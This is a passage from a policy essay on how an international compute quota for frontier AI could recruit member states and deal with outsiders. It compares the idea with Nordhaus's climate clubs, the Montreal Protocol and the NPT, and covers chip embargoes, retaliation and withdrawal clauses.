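Nordhaus's club therefore penalises outsiders. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because it is meant to make countries join rather than to stop leakage. He simulated 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%, and found that none joined without a tariff.

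| Agreed carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Everyone joins at about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Everyone joins at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

A higher carbon price raises the cost of membership but not the cost of the tariff to non-members, so countries drop out. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target. A compute quota could fail in the same way. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP restricts countries with AI industries far more than a limit near the frontier would, so fewer of them would join under the same penalties.

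One of Nordhaus's examples shows why the tariff is so effective in his model. The other high-income countries have joined at a price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. It is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if members impose a 4% tariff. Of that difference, $15.6 billion is the loss it avoids from other members' tariffs, and $36.7 billion is its gain from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Members would not gain in this way from a chip embargo, because chipmakers lose sales unless other customers take the chips at the same price.

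Later models differ on how well a club would work. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best achievable club would need a 50% tariff, and that Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran would still stay out. These countries have the most to lose from a carbon price because they sell fossil fuels. A government that expects its economy and armed forces to depend on frontier AI might resist a quota just as firmly.

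*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* is more favourable to the idea. It estimates that a club could deliver 33% of the ideal worldwide carbon reduction if the European Union founded it alone, and 68% if the United States and China were also founders. Carbon border taxes without the threat of exclusion deliver only 3.4% of what ideal carbon pricing would achieve. A border charge on training compute would probably be an equally poor way to recruit members.

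The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that the club's tariffs would break the trade rule against discriminating between countries, and that changing the rule would need the agreement of every WTO member, including the countries facing the tariff. Nordhaus wants the rule amended and retaliation banned, but he presents his results as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He also warns that the club could damage the world trading system.

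Nordhaus's analysis favours setting the same limit on every training run over dividing compute allowances among countries. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally but a majority can change the split, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. Nordhaus thinks the Kyoto Protocol had this weakness, because its members had to divide a stock of emission permits. A quota that divides compute allowances would have it too, whereas with one limit on every training run, countries would have only a single number to negotiate.

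### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its trade rules for non-member states are the closest precedent for penalties under a compute quota.

| Goods | Example | What the parties did | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals themselves | CFCs in bulk | Banned imports from non-parties, and later exports to them | AI chips |
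| Products containing them | Refrigerators, aerosol cans | Agreed a list in 1991 and banned imports from non-parties | Models and AI services |
| Products made with them but not containing them | Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible | Goods designed or made with a model |

A finished circuit board shows little sign of the solvent used to clean it, so customs officers would have had to rely on the factory's paperwork. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods developed with uncertified AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason, and it would cover far more products.

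The comparison also makes the controls on models look more workable than they are. An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a model does not contain the computation that produced it, so it is more like the cleaned circuit board. Of the three equivalents, only chips are physical objects that an inspector can count.

The trade bans were only one reason every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid for their switch away from CFCs. Frontier training compute has no comparable substitute, so states would have to give up more under a quota.

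The protocol also protected its first members from having to act alone. It took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A quota regime could copy this rule, but it would need a higher threshold or a list of required members, because the United States has 72% of AI compute and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself.

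### Proposals that tie chips to membership

The AI proposals use access to chips where Nordhaus uses a tariff. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and denying chips and cloud computing to states that might undercut them. A member that broke the safety rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Most states could join if they accepted all three commitments.

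The benefits could include subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to lead in identifying what would attract them. He also warns that a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave with them. Services are safer than hardware because members can switch off a departing state's access to a data centre but cannot easily recover chips from its territory. However, the possibility of being cut off makes services less attractive to a government that fears dependence.

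*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Under the agreement, a new International AI Agency would help to set safety rules and monitor compliance, and members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to states that did not comply. Members would first register each chip, then trace its owners and carry out random audits, then require security features in the hardware, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agency.

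Belfield expects the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment to support the agreement because they would want to avoid creating "compute havens", his term, by analogy with tax havens, for countries that attract AI developers with looser rules. A state that has restrained its own developers has little reason to sell chips to such a country, because the sale would undermine both the seller's regulation and its industry.

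Research on data-centre costs partly supports him. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and has a similar price everywhere, so only a very large subsidy would change where a company builds. A chip embargo therefore denies a haven the most important input, which cheap land or low taxes can't replace.

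But they also found that speed matters more than any other local condition. A one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A country that approves sites quickly could become a haven without meaning to, and its government might resent being treated as one. Chip-exporting countries also have companies that want to sell chips, so Belfield's argument is stronger after those countries have adopted a strict quota than while they are still deciding.

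### Offers and threats in the MIRI plan

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small states to hesitate because early members must monitor many non-members, which is expensive relative to a small economy. The team proposes that the United States, China and other large founders do most of this monitoring at first. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Funded jobs in safer research would make it more expensive for an outsider to hire former AI developers.

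States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The coalition could add restrictions on raw materials, wider economic sanctions and visa bans. If any state, member or not, came close to building superintelligence, the response would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries deal with a state that seeks forbidden weapons. Both precedents are discouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Sabotage delayed Iran's programme, but delay is worth less to a regime that would fail if an outsider succeeded even once. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country would risk a war, and that risk might be greater than the risk from the training run, unless one shares MIRI's view that the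 run would probably kill everyone.

### Would other states join readily?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is much more optimistic about recruitment. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says the plan describes worldwide participation as "surprisingly easy", and objects that this assumes away political conflicts. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions, access to technology and their share of industrial profits. Plan A would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which Friedman thinks treats both host countries merely as convenient locations.

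Both views can be right about different countries. A state with no frontier developers and few chips gives up little by joining, and would lose a lot by refusing if the United States and China jointly controlled the chip supply. The payoff table suggests that such states would join for modest benefits. But the chip controls depend on the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, so these two can demand concessions in return. They might well join, but on terms that Plan A's planners have not worked out.

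Applicants would also want to know how the regime makes decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the AI Futures Project's plan, criticizes the plan for describing compute monitoring in detail but including no decision procedures. A government can hardly judge whether membership is worthwhile without knowing whether it could vote on changes to the limit.

### Retaliation and rival blocs

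Penalties can discourage states from joining if outsiders retaliate. Suppose there are ten similar countries, and every member restricts trade with every outsider and vice versa, which costs each country $0.5 billion per restricted relationship. In a club of three, each member loses $3.5 billion because there are seven outsiders, while each outsider loses $1.5 billion. In a club of seven, each member loses $1.5 billion and each outsider loses $3.5 billion. Penalties therefore encourage countries to leave a small club and to join a large one. Simulations of climate clubs with retaliation show a similar threshold.

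The regime's size should be measured here by its members' weight in trade, not their share of AI compute. China has a small share of compute but dominates the processing of rare earths, which many industries need. It tightened its controls on rare-earth exports in October 2025, and in the truce that followed, the United States suspended a new export-control rule. Members of a quota regime without China would have to expect similar pressure. They could offer benefits first and hold back most penalties until the membership is large, but leakage would then go unpunished in the early years, when fewer states are members.

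Excluded states might also develop frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their existing and planned computing capacity and probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would take significantly more investment. A strict quota would make keeping up easier by stopping the frontier from advancing.

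Such a bloc would start with little computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing below 5%. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Unless China supplied its chips, the bloc would also have to buy them from the existing supply chain, which a US-led regime could close to it. O'Keefe accepts that his scheme would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside, and says members may then have to admit China.

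### Fairness to the states being sorted

A Völkerrechtsblog article compares the American chip tiers of 2025 with the NPT, which many developing countries saw as a way to lock in the existing hierarchy. Countries in the middle tier had no forum for contesting their place. A quota regime that denied chips to non-members would also sort states into groups. The article acknowledges that any fairer replacement for the tiers would do the same, but it favors rules that the affected states help to write. Its example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Cold War export-control group CoCom in 1996 and had more members and published control lists.

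Belfield expects critics, including large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to call his agreement hierarchical. He replies that export controls already divide the world and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in. This reply was stronger in 2024, when he could assume the controls would last. Washington has since dropped the tiers in its export controls and begun to consider sales of some advanced chips to China, so a state might reasonably wait for better terms instead of joining.

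A uniform limit on training has an advantage over the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, because it would bind the leading states too. But those states would keep the models they had already trained, and a latecomer under the same limit could not match the largest of them until algorithms improved. Sharing access to those models would partly address this disadvantage. Members could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that could show they complied, although this would weaken the incentive to join.

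### A great power that stays out

Penalties that would sway a medium-sized country may have little effect on China or the United States, because either might value leadership in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and see it as vital to national survival. Each also has enough chips to keep training frontier models for years. Belfield thinks a first agreement would probably consist of American allies without China, so it would have to rely on denying China compute rather than persuading it to join.

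The best inducement for a great power to join may be its rival's restraint. In the payoff table, a country benefited equally from other states' restraint whether or not it joined. That would change if the United States said it would resume training unless China accepted the same limit, because China would then lose the benefit of American restraint by staying out. A coalition that adopts a quota unconditionally gives up this bargaining power, although it may gain trust by going first.

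Countries that agree to limit themselves if others do are still tempted to cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that each side gains an advantage by secretly building a more powerful AI than the treaty allows, however dangerous both believe AI to be. On this view, greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would still cheat on it. Another commenter replied that countries sometimes honour commitments against their narrow interest. Good inspection would make this disagreement less important, because a country that expects to be caught gains little by cheating.

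Friedman points out that inspection can show whether a state has broken an agreement but cannot make the state want to remain in it. To attract China, Plan A gives it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The two governments may be able to agree on terms, particularly if a serious accident frightens them, but chip controls and tariffs do not create terms that both would accept.

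### Limits that rise when outsiders catch up

States may be more willing to join if the rules protect them from being overtaken. A treaty could raise the members' limit automatically when a non-member approaches it. In the running example, the members' limit is 6 units and leakage has brought the largest outside run to 7. Suppose the treaty lets members train with one unit more than the largest known outside run, and outsiders double their largest run each year.

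| Largest run (units) | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Members under the clause | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| Leading developer without a quota | 10 | 50 | 250 |

The members stay ahead, and the frontier still grows much more slowly than it would without a quota. A dangerous run of 50 units happens after about 34 months, almost exactly when outsiders would have reached that size anyway. But this assumes that outsiders don't learn from the members' larger models. If copying let outsiders triple their largest run each year, the dangerous run would come after 21 months.

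The clause would also reward leakage. A developer in a member country could seek a higher limit by helping a foreign partner train a large model, or by exaggerating what outsiders had done. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. Members could reduce the risk of exaggeration by requiring proof of a completed training run, but a secret military project might overtake them before they had the proof.

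MIRI's agreement takes the opposite approach to progress by non-members. Better algorithms in a non-member state make smaller clusters dangerous, so the agreement's technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research when delay would threaten security. A change lasts 30 days unless the governing council objects. This lets the limits adjust as the danger changes, but members would have to accept tighter rules just when an outsider is gaining on them.

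### The right to leave

A withdrawal clause is a blunter protection against being overtaken. Finke recommends four months' notice, which matches the record time for building a frontier data centre. A member that gives notice when an outsider starts construction should therefore be free to train by the time the site opens. A longer notice period could leave the member bound while the outsider moved ahead. Four months is shorter than most treaties require, falling at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey.

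Finke's estimate uses the fastest case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that AI data centres take an average of about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States. Members could usually allow a longer notice period and still respond in time, particularly if they tracked chip shipments and saw the outsider's preparations early. Finke notes that his estimate assumes members can't do this reliably.

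A short notice period protects the state that leaves at the expense of those that remain. A departing member may already have the chips and data centres it needs, so it could start a large training run on the day its obligations end. Its announcement would give the others a reason to leave too, and the quota could collapse within months of one departure. An easy exit would also encourage developers to keep large clusters ready. Finke sees a similar problem with a fixed expiry date, because developers who expect no renewal would use the last months to prepare.

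MIRI's proposal would make leaving much harder. A state that withdraws would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for superintelligence, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. This would remove most of the advantage of leaving. The requirement may also keep great powers from joining, since they would have to promise to give up their hardware if they withdrew. Inspectors could not force the United States or China to keep that promise.

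States might still leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The convention makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks could include a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting a compute quota today would foresee leakage. A government that felt trapped might cheat or leave anyway, as North Korea left the NPT in a withdrawal that the United Nations still does not recognise.
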